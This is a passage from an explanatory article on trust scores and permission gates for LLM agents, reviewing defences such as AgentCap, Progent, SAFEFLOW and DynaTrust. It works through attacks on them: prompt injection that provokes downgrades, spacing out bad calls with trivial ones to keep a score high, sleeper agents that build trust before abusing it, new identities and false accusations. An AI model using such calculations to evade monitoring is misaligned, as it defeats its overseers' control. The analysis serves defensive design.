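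*AgentCap* describes no way out of the sandbox, so an operator would have to supply one. Lifting the sandbox without changing the score would achieve little, because an agent at 0.274 would still be below the limit and would need 129 normal calls before it could send money. Resetting the score to 0.8 would restore all the lost permissions at once and leave in place whatever made the agent misbehave. As a middle course, the operator could release the agent with only read-only tools that have very low thresholds and let it rebuild its score by using them. Nipu and colleagues include a separate recovery step for each component of trust. For instance, if an agent's factual reliability collapses, their system can start checking its claims against an outside source. Unlike waiting for routine calls to raise the score, such a step addresses the reason the score fell.

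Requiring a person to release the agent from the sandbox is reasonable if sandboxing is rare and usually justified, but it becomes a burden if false alarms are common or if outsiders can cause them.

### Provoking a downgrade

An attacker can lower an honest agent's score by getting it to request actions that AgentCap will refuse. For example, a customer of the shop might paste in a message telling the agent to send money to three accounts. If the agent obeys, AgentCap denies all three transfers, but the agent's score falls from 0.8 to 0.274 and the shop loses its customer service. The AgentCap paper reports that, without AgentCap, injected instructions led GPT-4o to carry out the attacker's action in 45.63% of cases on one benchmark. This suggests that the attack could work on some models, though a model that ignores such instructions would keep its score.

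Cutting off an agent that follows hostile instructions is sensible, because the agent is unsafe for as long as those instructions are in its context. But AgentCap keeps a score for each agent, even though the hostile text is in only one conversation. If the shop runs one agent for all its customers, the customer who pasted in the message can stop the agent from giving refunds to everyone else.

The idea of using a safeguard to deny service is older than tool permissions for agents. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed that attackers could exploit the false positives of chatbot safeguards to block legitimate users' requests. Designers of tool controls have often set this problem aside. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), which proposes a comparable gate in front of an agent's tools, explicitly excludes denial of service from its scope, and the security goal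 in *AgentCap* covers only unauthorised actions.

Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, showed that an attacker can provoke a downgrade under a different defence, SED (Self-Evolving Defense), which analyses harmful episodes and writes rules to prevent similar ones. The researchers hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly identified the episode as harmful but tended to write a rule against adding people in general. In ten runs with a Nemotron model, the number of legitimate invitation and membership tasks the agent completed fell from all 50 to 18. The agent still did unrelated tasks normally, and none of 60 attempts at the original kind of attack succeeded, so an operator who monitored only for successful attacks would have missed the problem.

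The attack did not get started against three other models because they ignored the hidden instruction, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. Even without an attacker, SED's judge sometimes treated acceptable actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful. Noor and Jiang partly fixed this by testing each proposed rule on invented legitimate requests before saving it. In a separate batch of runs, this raised success on legitimate tasks from 52% to 88%.

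False warnings can have the same effect even when no call is denied. Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, planted fake compliance notices in documents and measured how often agents abandoned tasks they could otherwise complete. Under the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Flash did so in 9.8% of 51 cases. Adding an instruction to put caution first raised the rate to 86.3%, and also raised it for the two other models tested. On a set of 15 tasks, labelling each text with its source and telling the agent to verify warnings against official records raised the completion rate from 13% to 100% for Gemini and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. Xiao supplied correct source labels, which a real system would have to produce itself.

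AgentCap tracks where sensitive arguments come from, so it could use the same records to decide what to penalize. If it denies a transfer because the account number came from a customer's message, it could restrict that conversation and leave the agent's score alone. It could also wait for several bad readings in a row before cutting off tools, which would reduce false alarms in TRAP too. *IPEK* (2026) does this in networks of connected vehicles, excluding a vehicle only after its trust has stayed low for several consecutive rounds. Waiting would be less dangerous in AgentCap because its other six conditions would still apply during the delay. However, the rounds would have to be periods of time, since an agent can make three calls in seconds.

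### Spacing out bad calls

An attacker who wants to use the agent rather than disable it tries to keep the score high. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) describes the on-off attack, in which a participant alternates good and bad behaviour to keep its trust above the threshold. The paper recommends making trust fall faster than it rises. AgentCap does this, which slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

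Suppose an agent with a trust score of 0.8 makes a bad transfer that passes all seven checks, and the surrounding software later labels it abnormal. The score drops to 0.56. After 79 normal calls, the agent can make another bad transfer, and it can repeat this cycle indefinitely without coming close to being sandboxed. That is one recognised bad transfer in every 80 calls, or 12 or 13 in every 1,000. Each bad transfer that nobody labels as abnormal raises the score.

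The 79 calls needn't be difficult or important, so an agent could just read the balance 79 times. AgentCap's own checks would take about 12 milliseconds in total, and the model could probably produce the calls within minutes. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) found a similar weakness in networks of connected devices, where a score based on a fast-moving average detected attacks quickly but also let attackers regain their reputation quickly.

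Giving low-risk calls less credit, or none, would make the score harder to rebuild with trivial work. *An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (2025) increases the penalty as bad transactions accumulate, which would lengthen each cycle. A growing penalty would also hurt an honest agent that has had several false alarms, unless the system can correct the record when a person finds an alarm was mistaken.

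### What the experiments measured

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office work and 949 attacked versions of them. They also used InjecAgent, which has 1,054 attacked cases. In each row below, the figure without AgentCap comes first:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Change in tasks completed without attack |
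|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0% | 75.68% → 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0% | 72.96% → 65.37% | −5.9 points |

The reductions in attacks are too large to be due to chance. The losses on unattacked tasks are less certain, because each condition ran only once and the task sets were small. The 7.2-point loss is seven of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and the 11.7-point loss is six of the 51 unattacked cases that the authors built from InjecAgent.

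Two features of the tests favour AgentCap. The authors wrote each AgentDojo policy after reading the descriptions of the user tasks, whereas a shop has to write its policy before knowing what customers will ask. The attacks also came from existing benchmarks, so nobody had designed them to get round AgentCap. However, the authors finalised the policies before the runs and included nothing about particular attack texts.

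Some attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o only required the agent to write something, which no check on tool calls can prevent. Others exploited an argument that the policy didn't check, or planted a value in a field that the policy author had left unlabelled.

These runs don't show how much the trust score contributes, because they compare an agent that has all of AgentCap's checks with one that has none. The checks on intent and on the source of arguments may account for the whole improvement. The paper doesn't report how often a score fell below a threshold or how many agents ended up in the sandbox. Five smaller scenarios test individual mechanisms, such as forbidden combinations and limits on passing permissions to other agents, but none tests the score.

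The only experiment on the score varied its settings one at a time, in 23 configurations, and counted the anomalies needed to sandbox an agent. The answer ranged from one to ten. All the anomalies came in a row, so the count is simply the smallest n for which

starting score × (1 − loss per anomaly)ⁿ < sandbox threshold

Every entry in the published results follows from this formula. The recovery rate made no difference at any of the four values tried, because the agent made no normal calls during which its trust score could recover.

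The authors also report that each configuration authorised the one legitimate request in its trial, but one request per trial gives little evidence about false alarms. In one configuration the agent started with a score of 0.6, too low for the money-transfer grant, so the request must have been for a permission with a lower threshold. A useful test would run honest agents through thousands of ordinary calls and record how often each permission was unavailable.

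The tasks lost on AgentDojo give a rough idea of what such a test might find. If each of GPT-5.4's seven lost tasks involved one mistaken denial, and tasks took five calls on average, the false-alarm rate would be about 1.4% and an agent's average score would settle near 0.69. Both assumptions are guesses, but they make it plausible that an honest agent would score below 0.8 most of the time.

Mistakes in the policy can also cause false alarms. AgentCap includes a program that analyses policies before use. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could ever get permission to delete a customer, because the rules both required and forbade the same combination. Without that analysis, an agent asked to delete a customer would have lost 30% of its score on every attempt.

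### Progent, a gate without a score

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) controls tool calls without keeping a score. A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls according to the tool and its arguments, and the system blocks any call that matches no rule. The shop could write its limit directly as a rule that allows calls to the refund tool for amounts up to $50. When Progent blocks a call, it normally returns the reason to the agent and lets it continue. Denials do not change the agent's permissions, even if someone provokes a thousand of them.

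Progent instead changes permissions with the task. A language model writes a first policy from the user's request and proposes revisions as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical formula has a solution, then checks whether the new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. If it does, the revision needs approval. Otherwise, Progent applies it automatically.

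In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires reading other emails and posting a summary on Slack, and adding the tools for these tasks needs approval. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent restricts messages to that name without asking for approval. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if the model that writes the policy follows this instruction, the solver identifies the new permission as an expansion, and an approver can refuse it.

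On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even with every expansion approved automatically to imitate a careless user. Keeping the first policy unchanged gave a rate of 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of revisions needed approval.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao reran Progent on their version of AgentDojo and report that AgentCap let through fewer attacks and completed more tasks. With GPT-4o, AgentCap completed 78.35% of unattacked tasks and Progent completed 68.04%. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute the gap to Progent's generated policies, which often blocked legitimate tool arguments that the model hadn't anticipated. But people who could see the tasks wrote AgentCap's policies, while a model wrote a new Progent policy for each request. The comparison therefore shows the value of careful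 policy writing, but not whether a trust score helps.

Progent is open to a similar provoked downgrade. Shi, He and their co-authors call narrowing safe because it only removes permissions, which is true with respect to harmful calls. But the model that revises the policy reads untrusted tool results, so a malicious email might cause it to remove the permission to post on Slack. Progent would apply that change at once, while restoring the permission would need approval. They tested three attacks on the policy model, all meant to get harmful calls through rather than to make the policy too narrow. An overly narrow policy would at least last only until the end of the task, because the next request starts with a new one.

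### A score inside fixed limits

In *The Agent Access Model*, published by the internet company Cloudflare in August 2026, Silverlock argues that enforcement shouldn't rely on signals an attacker can influence. An attacker can write some of the text that a system might use to infer whether an agent means well. Silverlock would therefore narrow the agent's permissions, so that less depends on judging the agent correctly. Before a task starts, a person or an existing policy sets the most it may do, and nothing that happens during the task can raise that limit.

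Permissions can still shrink through what Silverlock calls a Trust Ratchet, which is triggered by events listed in advance rather than by an estimate of the agent's conduct. In his example, an agent reconciling a company's ledgers is initially allowed to contact the payment processor's support desk. When it fetches a protected financial report, the system removes that permission before letting the agent see the contents. If the agent then follows an instruction hidden in a ledger to attach the account history to a support case, the attempt fails, however persuasive the instruction is. The removed permission returns only in a newly authorised task.

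Silverlock also distrusts repeated denials as evidence, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. He lets denials prompt a human review of future tasks but never widen the permissions for the current task. AgentCap has the opposite problem, because an attacker can use repeated denials to take permissions away.

An attacker can still provoke a downgrade when the triggers are fixed. For example, an injected message could persuade the ledger agent to fetch the report before it has finished with the support desk. The company would lose that task, but the next day's reconciliation would start with full permissions. With a score attached to the agent, the lowered score could still restrict it the next day.

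The argument for scores is that fixed rules miss problems their author didn't foresee. In its guidance on secure agents, Google considers neither rules nor a model's judgement sufficient alone. According to InfoQ (2026), Google's Beyond Zero access model combines static policies with dynamic controls for riskier situations, and a warning sign can trigger further verification as well as containment. Asking for verification is often a better first response than a downgrade. An honest agent's user can confirm a payment in seconds, and a false alarm then means one question instead of 79 lost calls.

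AgentCap's score can also work within fixed limits. An attacker who raises the score still can't pay an account that fails the source check or make a second transfer with a token that allows only one. Lowering the score can cause denials but can't grant permissions. If the owner would accept the full set of permissions even without a score, manipulating the score mainly threatens the service's availability.

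That protection weakens if the owner allows an action only because the score is supposed to guard it. Suppose the shop wouldn't normally let an agent pay $500 refunds but adds a grant for them with a threshold of 0.9. An agent that starts at 0.8 reaches the threshold after 69 normal calls, which could all be order lookups. Even 69 carefully checked, mistake-free refunds would be compatible with a failure rate of 4.2%, more than six times the 0.66% that the shop can tolerate at that level.

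## Reputation rules against agents that build trust and then abuse it

An agent that looks up 69 orders before it is allowed to pay $500 refunds could be doing its job or preparing a theft. A sleeper agent behaves well until it has enough trust to do harm. Its maker may have trained a hidden trigger into the model, or a dishonest company may have connected its own agent to the shop's systems. Until it starts to misbehave, it produces only good trust signals, so a rule that promotes agents on their record will also promote a sleeper agent.

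People used the same trick on early online marketplaces. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) describes three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase. Several trust scores for language-model agents now use the formula that Jøsang and Ismail proposed for rating traders.

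### Counting good and bad outcomes

Suppose an agent has produced r good outcomes and s bad ones. The Beta reputation system rates it as

rating = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)

The rating estimates the chance that the next outcome will be good. It starts from a uniform prior, which treats every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any evidence. Bayes' rule combines this prior with the two counts to give a beta distribution, which shows how plausible each reliability is. The rating is the mean of this distribution, called the posterior mean.

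If the shop's agent has paid seven refunds correctly and one wrongly, its rating is (7 + 1) ÷ (7 + 1 + 2), or 0.80. Another correct refund would raise the rating to 9/11, or 0.82, and another mistake would lower it to 8/11, or 0.73. An agent with no record starts at 0.50.

The rating doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An agent with 79 good outcomes and 19 bad ones also scores 0.80. There is a 90% chance that an agent's true reliability lies between 0.57 and 0.96 after the eight refunds, and between roughly 0.73 and 0.86 after the 98 outcomes. A rule that compares only the mean with a threshold gives the same result for both agents.

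Sleeper agents also violate one of the formula's assumptions. The Beta model is static, meaning it assumes that each participant has a fixed chance of success, which it estimates from past interactions (ElSalamouny, 2009). A sleeper's chance of success changes when it turns, but its earlier good outcomes keep its rating up afterwards.

Two adjustments make the rating fall faster. Forgetting multiplies the old counts by a factor below 1 before adding each new outcome. Jøsang and Ismail included it because a trader's behaviour may change. Some later designs also count each failure several times. The table shows what happens if an agent with 25 good outcomes then fails every time:

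| Rule | Failures needed to bring the rating below 0.50 |
|---|---|
| Plain counts | 26 |
| Each failure counts three times | 9 |
| Forgetting, with a factor of 0.9 | 7 |
| Both adjustments | 3 |

This speed also lowers the ratings of honest agents. With a factor of 0.9, even a perfect record counts as at most ten good outcomes, so the rating can't rise above 11/12, or about 0.92. If a monitor also raises false alarms on 10% of an honest agent's outcomes, and each false alarm counts three times, the rating averages about 0.71.

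### SAFEFLOW and the 49 clean operations

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses a Beta rating to decide when an agent may see more sensitive information. It gives agents and information numbered levels, where lower numbers mean more trust or more sensitivity. An agent can't see information with a lower number than its own. It can read information with a higher number, but must not act on it until a verifier, a more trusted language model, has checked it.

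When a task requires information above the agent's clearance, the verifier can promote the agent by one level if the agent's rating over its last 100 operations exceeds a threshold. The paper's suggested threshold is 0.98. If all operations count equally, an agent with no failures needs 49 successful operations, because 48 give a rating of exactly 0.98. An agent with one failure needs 98 successful operations. An agent with two would need 147, more than the 100-operation window can hold, so it has to wait until one of the failures drops out.

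A sleeper agent can easily behave well for 49 operations, and even for an ordinary agent, a clean record that short is weak evidence, as with AWS's 50-action window. Li and colleagues ask for a longer history, such as 150 or 200 operations, before a promotion of two or more levels. But they don't describe resetting the record after a promotion, so an agent might avoid that requirement by using the same operations to earn two single-level promotions.

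Operations don't in fact count equally in SAFEFLOW. Each has a weight that depends on the level of the information involved:

weight = c × e^(−k × level)

Here c and k are positive numbers that the operator chooses. Work with sensitive information therefore counts for more, which makes it harder to earn a promotion through trivial tasks. But the weighting can also keep an honest agent at a low level. If each operation open to it has a weight of 0.4, 100 flawless operations count as 40, and the rating reaches only 41/42, or 0.976. If the promotion threshold is higher than that, the agent can never reach it, because the window discards older work. The operator therefore has to choose the weights, the window and the threshold together.

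A single violation triggers a downgrade. The agent's new level is the level of the information it mishandled plus one. An agent at level 2 that leaks level-2 information moves to level 3, but if it misuses level-5 information it moves to level 6. This follows from the principle that an agent unfit to handle some information shouldn't see anything more sensitive. The level-2 agent therefore drops four levels for a mistake with nearly public material, but only one for leaking the most sensitive material it can see. Nearly public material is also the easiest for outsiders to write, so provoked downgrades like those in AgentCap could be especially severe here.

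Li and colleagues tested SAFEFLOW with ten models on 332 scenarios containing threats such as fake buttons and forged web pages. The models took unsafe actions in 56.3% to 78.9% of scenarios without SAFEFLOW and in none with it. These tests compared the whole system against no protection, so they don't show how well the rules for promotion and downgrading work.

### DynaTrust, a jury with a memory

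The most relevant experiments test *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a defence against sleeper agents in teams of agents that write code together and send each other instructions. A small language model screens each instruction and lets clearly harmless ones through. A jury of other agents, chosen for their expertise and high trust scores, judges the rest. Each juror's vote counts in proportion to its trust score times its stated confidence.

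The verdict then changes the sender's trust score, a Beta rating in which an unsafe instruction counts much more than a safe one. If the score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts the agent off and starts a replacement with the same role but none of its memory.

For the experiments, some of the coding agents behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then sent malicious instructions or code. Li and colleagues mixed ordinary programming tasks with attack triggers at a ratio of five to one. They used four frameworks for running teams of agents and five language models, and report these averages:

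| Defence | Attacks blocked | Ordinary tasks completed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Isolation after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

The share of attacks blocked excludes the roughly 7% that the underlying models refused on their own. AgentShield, an earlier defence that judges each interaction separately, blocked 48.7%.

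Isolating an agent after one failed check blocked only 2.4 percentage points more attacks than DynaTrust, but the team of agents completed 18.4 points fewer tasks. This is some of the best evidence on asymmetric rules, because the agents ran on real language models and the false alarms came from real checking errors. When checks are this noisy, the useful work lost by downgrading an agent immediately far outweighs the harm prevented, unless each additional attack would be very damaging.

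Li and colleagues also ran DynaTrust without its trust record. Averaged over the 20 combinations of framework and model, the share of attacks blocked fell from about 92% to 80%, and false alarms rose from about 2% to 7%. The screening and the jury can therefore block most attacks without the record.

Removing an agent through its trust score took much longer. In a case study of 100 turns with 20 attacks, the sleeper's score dropped visibly at turns 7 and 34 and partly recovered each time. DynaTrust cut the agent off only at turn 69, when its score reached 0.226. Until then, the team depended on the screening model and the jury to catch each attack.

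A more patient sleeper agent would last longer. An agent that attacks on every fifth turn will have a long-run score below 0.3 only if unsafe instructions count more than nine times as much as safe ones. Li and colleagues don't give the weight they used. If it was 10, with a uniform prior and equally important instructions, it would take 24 recognised attacks in a row to bring the score below 0.3 after 100 good turns, and 234 after 1,000. Their update rule doesn't discount older turns, so an agent with a longer record can attack more times before its score falls that low.

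Replacing the agent also has limits. If a malicious document corrupted the agent's memory, a copy without that memory should be safe. But if somebody trained the trigger into the model, the replacement will have the same trigger and a clean trust score. In the case study, the replacement reached a score of about 0.95 within a few turns.

### Five kinds of trust and the weakest one

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a trust-vulnerability paradox. As Nipu and colleagues summarise it, agents that trust each other more complete more tasks, but they also expose more information and drift further from what they are authorised to do. A team therefore can't avoid the risk of abused trust simply by having its agents trust each other less. The risk depends on how readily an agent accepts another's claims, what that acceptance permits, and how quickly someone can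 withdraw the permission.

Nipu and colleagues claim that their design, Trust-Gated Capability Control, resolves the paradox. It keeps five Beta ratings, called layers, for each agent. These cover the accuracy of the agent's claims (epistemic trust), its cooperation (behavioural trust), its adherence to its role, its social accountability and its compliance with institutional rules. An agent that is always agreeable can't fully offset false claims with a high behavioural rating.

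Each layer uses forgetting and gives failures an extra weight w. If the agent passes a fraction of its checks, called its reliability, the good count settles in proportion to the reliability and the bad count in proportion to w times the failure rate. The forgetting factor cancels out, leaving a long-run trust of

trust = reliability ÷ (reliability + w × (1 − reliability))

With w = 3 and a reliability of 90%, the formula gives the 0.75 used in the comparison with AgentCap. If the agent's reliability falls to 30%, its trust eventually falls to 0.125, and forgetting affects only how quickly this happens.

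The system then reduces the trust in each later layer according to any shortfall in the layers it depends on. In the paper's simulation, all four other layers depend on epistemic trust:

effective trust = own trust × (1 − c × (1 − epistemic trust))

The coupling c runs from 0 (no dependence) to 1 (full dependence). A composite score averages the five results, giving the lowest the most influence. To receive a grant, the agent needs a composite above the grant's threshold and a high enough score in every layer the grant specifies.

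### Why a sleeper lost its grant within three steps

Nipu and colleagues tested the design on a simulated sleeper agent, without using a language model. For 80 steps, the agent passed about 90% of its checks in every layer. Its epistemic reliability then fell to 30% while its behavioural reliability stayed at 93%. Over 400 runs, the system took an average of 3.1 steps (median two) to revoke a high-risk grant with a threshold of 0.55. A rule based only on behavioural trust would never have revoked it.

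That is fast for a score based on dozens of earlier checks, perhaps because honest agents were already close to the threshold. The paper doesn't state the coupling, c, used in the simulation, but its other settings allow an estimate. If c is 1 and every layer has settled at 0.75, the four dependent layers each have an effective trust of 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. The composite is then about 0.58, only 0.03 above the threshold.

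The following figures are calculations from the published settings, with equal weights on the layers, and are not results from the paper:

| Coupling to epistemic trust | Honest agent's composite | Steps until an average sleeper falls below 0.55 | Time an honest agent spends below 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (c = 1) | 0.58 | 3 | about a quarter |
| Half (c = 0.5) | 0.67 | 19 | under 1% |
| None (c = 0) | 0.75 | 28 | practically none |

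The top row closely matches the reported speed. It implies that roughly one sleeper in four was already below the threshold when it began abusing trust, which would help explain why the median is lower than the average. With half coupling, honest agents would almost always keep their grant, but a sleeper would keep it for 19 steps. The paper's system gradually shifts weight to the layer causing harm, which would shorten the two longer waits somewhat.

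Nipu and colleagues don't report how often honest agents lost the grant, so it's unclear whether the speed came from good detection or from a threshold set too high. Running the same simulation without a sleeper and counting the revocations would show which.

The paper also proves that an agent can't keep a high-risk grant by raising its behavioural trust if its epistemic trust is low enough. With equal weights, the composite can never exceed about 1.31 times the lowest effective trust, so revocation at a threshold of 0.55 is guaranteed once epistemic trust falls below 0.42. The average simulated sleeper would take about 30 steps to reach that point. Revocation can happen sooner, as it did in the simulation, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

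A more serious limitation is the assumption that every layer has an informative check. The simulated sleeper starts making false claims when it turns, and the epistemic check detects them, but a competent thief would have no reason to make false claims. The shop's agent could answer every factual question correctly, follow its role and cooperate with its colleagues, then send one refund to an accomplice. All five ratings would stay high because every layer's check would miss the theft. The theorem shows that one falling rating can stop an agent, but someone still has to build a check whose result the agent can't fake.

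### Earning trust cheaply and spending it

A sleeper can build up a Beta rating with trivial calls, as it can with AgentCap's score. Jøsang and Ismail address this by weighting each outcome by the value of the transaction. If a correct $500 refund counts as one good outcome and smaller refunds count in proportion, the agent would need to pay more than $24,000 in correct refunds to exceed a rating of 0.98. An agent limited to $50 a payment would need more than 480 correct refunds, so honest agents would also wait much longer to reach that rating.

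Weighting ratings by value doesn't stop an agent that does valuable work honestly until it finds something worth more to steal. Jøsang and Ismail describe reputation as an asset that its owner can cash in through one large fraud. Fixed limits such as Silverlock's reduce the gain from such a fraud, whatever the agent's rating.

A long record of good outcomes also protects an agent after it starts to misbehave. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses a Beta rating to decide which agents may write to a shared memory. In a synthetic test, an agent made 100 normal entries and then 100 that contradicted established facts. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, below the 0.3 threshold at which the system blocks further writing. Bhardwaj presents this as successful detection, and no honest agent lost access. But if each bad entry added the same amount to the bad count, the score crossed 0.3 only after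 about 77 of them, when the shared memory would already have been badly contaminated.

Forgetting reduces this protection by giving old good outcomes less weight. It also gives old failures less weight, so an agent that has done harm can wait until they count for little. In the simulation of Trust-Gated Capability Control, the forgetting factor is 0.985, so any outcome loses half its weight after about 46 more checks.

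### Alternating good and bad conduct

Spacing out harmful actions, as in the on-off attack on AgentCap, also works against a Beta rating. For a score with forgetting and a threshold T, the long-run trust formula gives the largest share of recognised failures that leaves the average score at the threshold:

largest share = (1 − T) ÷ (1 − T + w × T)

With a threshold of 0.55 and w = 3, an agent can fail 21% of its checks in a layer before its average for that layer falls below the threshold. With DynaTrust's threshold of 0.3 and a weight of 10, the share is 19%. Raising the weight to 100 reduces that share to 2.3%.

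That stricter setting would nearly exclude honest agents too. Li and colleagues report a 2.2% false-alarm rate for DynaTrust on ordinary tasks. If an honest agent's instructions set off false alarms at that rate, its long-run score would be about 0.31. A weight can't separate honest agents from attackers when both produce bad signals equally often. A better check could separate them, and so could a separate rule for serious harm, like Bara's immediate downgrade after one critical error.

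### A new name after a downgrade

A dishonest agent with a ruined score may return under a new identity. Jøsang and Ismail note that a trader can erase bad feedback by changing his name, but they assume that some form of authentication prevents such changes. The benefit of a new name depends on the score newcomers start with. A Beta rating with a uniform prior starts them at 0.50, higher than the score of an agent that has failed more often than it has succeeded. DynaTrust starts every agent at 1.0, so a new identity would immediately have full trust.

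Starting newcomers at the lowest authority level removes most of the benefit of escaping a bad reputation by returning under a new identity, but it also slows down honest newcomers. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) says that such systems should help people judge a service before relying on it and let serious providers show what they are worth. Providers kept at the lowest level have little opportunity to show this.

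The alternative is to attach the record to something harder to replace than the agent's name, such as the company that runs it. The shop already knows whether a "new" agent of its own is the old model with the same instructions. For agents that outsiders connect, it could require that a verified company run them and penalize all of that company's agents when one commits fraud. One customer's compromised agent could then reduce access for many honest ones, so the shared penalty should depend on whether the company caused the problem.

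### False reports about others

Where agents rate each other, a group can praise its own members and accuse its competitors. Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the reputation of whoever makes it. Under their formula, one complaint has the following weight:

| Record of the agent making the complaint | Bad outcomes added to the target's record |
|---|---|
| 1,000 good, none bad | almost 1 |
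| 5 good, none bad | 0.63 |
| 3 good, 3 bad | 0.29 |
| No record | 0 |

This makes newly created accounts useless as accusers. It doesn't help against a sleeper, whose complaints have nearly full weight because it has behaved well so far. Good work is also weak evidence of honest reporting. An agent that writes excellent code may still lie about another agent, especially if it would get that agent's job as a result.

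DynaTrust's jury is open to the same attack. A juror that reports complete confidence has as much influence as two equally trusted jurors that each report 0.5, so a liar can gain influence by claiming to be certain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes most of the chosen jurors are honest, and that a coordinated group could dominate the jury in its field. Requiring evidence that others can inspect, such as the log of a disputed payment, is safer than counting opinions. The shop would still need someone to judge the evidence, but a false accuser would have to forge the log as well as lie.

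### How language models trust their teammates

Language models in a team also decide for themselves how closely to check each other's work. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured these decisions in June 2026 with a survival game. Each of four agents knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escapes when someone submits all four answers correctly. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. An agent that submits a wrong answer dies, and if nobody submits anything, one agent dies at random.

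One teammate followed a script that determined when its answers were right. The same language model controlled the other three. Chen compared how much these three agents checked with and without memory of previous games. He measures trust by the drop in paid checks, which involves no claim about what the model believes.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory and a reliable teammate | Change |
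|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% |

The drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance. The large drops for the top four models would help a sleeper, since a few games of correct answers greatly reduce the chance that anyone checks the next one.

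Checking everything was no safer in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest survival rate, 43.8%, in the games with an unreliable teammate, and 99% of its deaths occurred because nobody submitted an answer. GPT-5.1 checked least in those games and survived most often, at 84.4%. The result depends heavily on the game's rules, under which players die if they take too long. A shop loses much less by holding a refund overnight, so more checking could be worthwhile there.

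After the scripted teammate made a mistake in the first game, the models differed in whom they checked. GPT-5.1 aimed 7% of its checks at that teammate's puzzle without memory and 48% with memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 3% to 28%. The two Claude models spread their checks across the team instead of singling out the teammate at fault. Broad checking could catch an accomplice, but it also subjects honest teammates to extra checks because of another agent's failure.

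Trust returned more slowly than it had formed, and the timing of failures mattered more than their number. After two wrong answers in the first two games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 directed 57% of its later checks at the teammate responsible. When the wrong answers came in games one and five, the share was 24%, about the same as after a single mistake. The difference was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6, at 53% and 37%. A Beta rating without forgetting would treat the two patterns identically. The models' response is partly justified, because two failures in a row suggest that something has changed, while scattered ones may be ordinary error. But it also gives an attacker a reason to space out its failures.

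Chen ran only five or ten sequences of games per condition for each model, and the puzzles were simple arithmetic. The differences between models are therefore tentative, and they concern versions their makers have since replaced.

One schedule comes close to a sleeper agent's strategy. The scripted teammate answered correctly for three games, gave wrong answers in the next two and was reliable again for the last six. Over the games with correct answers, Opus averaged 2.51 checks per game and Sonnet 2.87, but those averages include the three games before the wrong answers. If the models checked in those three games as often as they did with a consistently reliable teammate, both made a little over three checks per game after the wrong answers. That is more than they made with a consistently reliable teammate, but well below the 4.86 and 5.30 they made when they had no history with the teammate.

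## Revoking access while work is still running

Under the rules described so far, a downgrade takes effect when the agent makes its next call. But the agent may already have started work that can finish without another call, so revocation has to stop that work too.

Suppose the shop's agent, at level 4, is arranging a $450 refund for a smashed chandelier when a monitor raises an alarm:

1. The agent reserves $450 with the payment provider, which checks the agent's access token and accepts.
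2. The agent puts a message ordering the refund in a queue. It delegates the rest of the task to a payments worker, a separate program that serves several of the shop's agents.
3. The alarm sounds. The shop cancels the agent's task, and the software running the agent confirms the cancellation.
4. The shop revokes the agent's token, and the issuer confirms the revocation.
5. The shop stops the agent's process, which exits.
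6. The worker reads the message and tells the provider to complete the reservation. It presents its own credential, which is still valid, so the provider pays the $450.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) uses a similar execution to show that all three confirmations can be true while the task is still running. The provider checked the agent's token in step 1 and had no reason to check it again in step 6. OAuth, the standard many services use for access tokens, lets clients ask the issuer to invalidate a particular token. That doesn't invalidate other credentials derived from the token or answers that services have cached, and it doesn't cancel work that a service has already accepted. Stopping the process doesn't empty the queue either.

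### Cancelling a run

Revoking access withdraws an agent's permission to do a task, while cancelling it is a request to stop. In the Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, the system that receives a cancellation request may be too late to carry it out.

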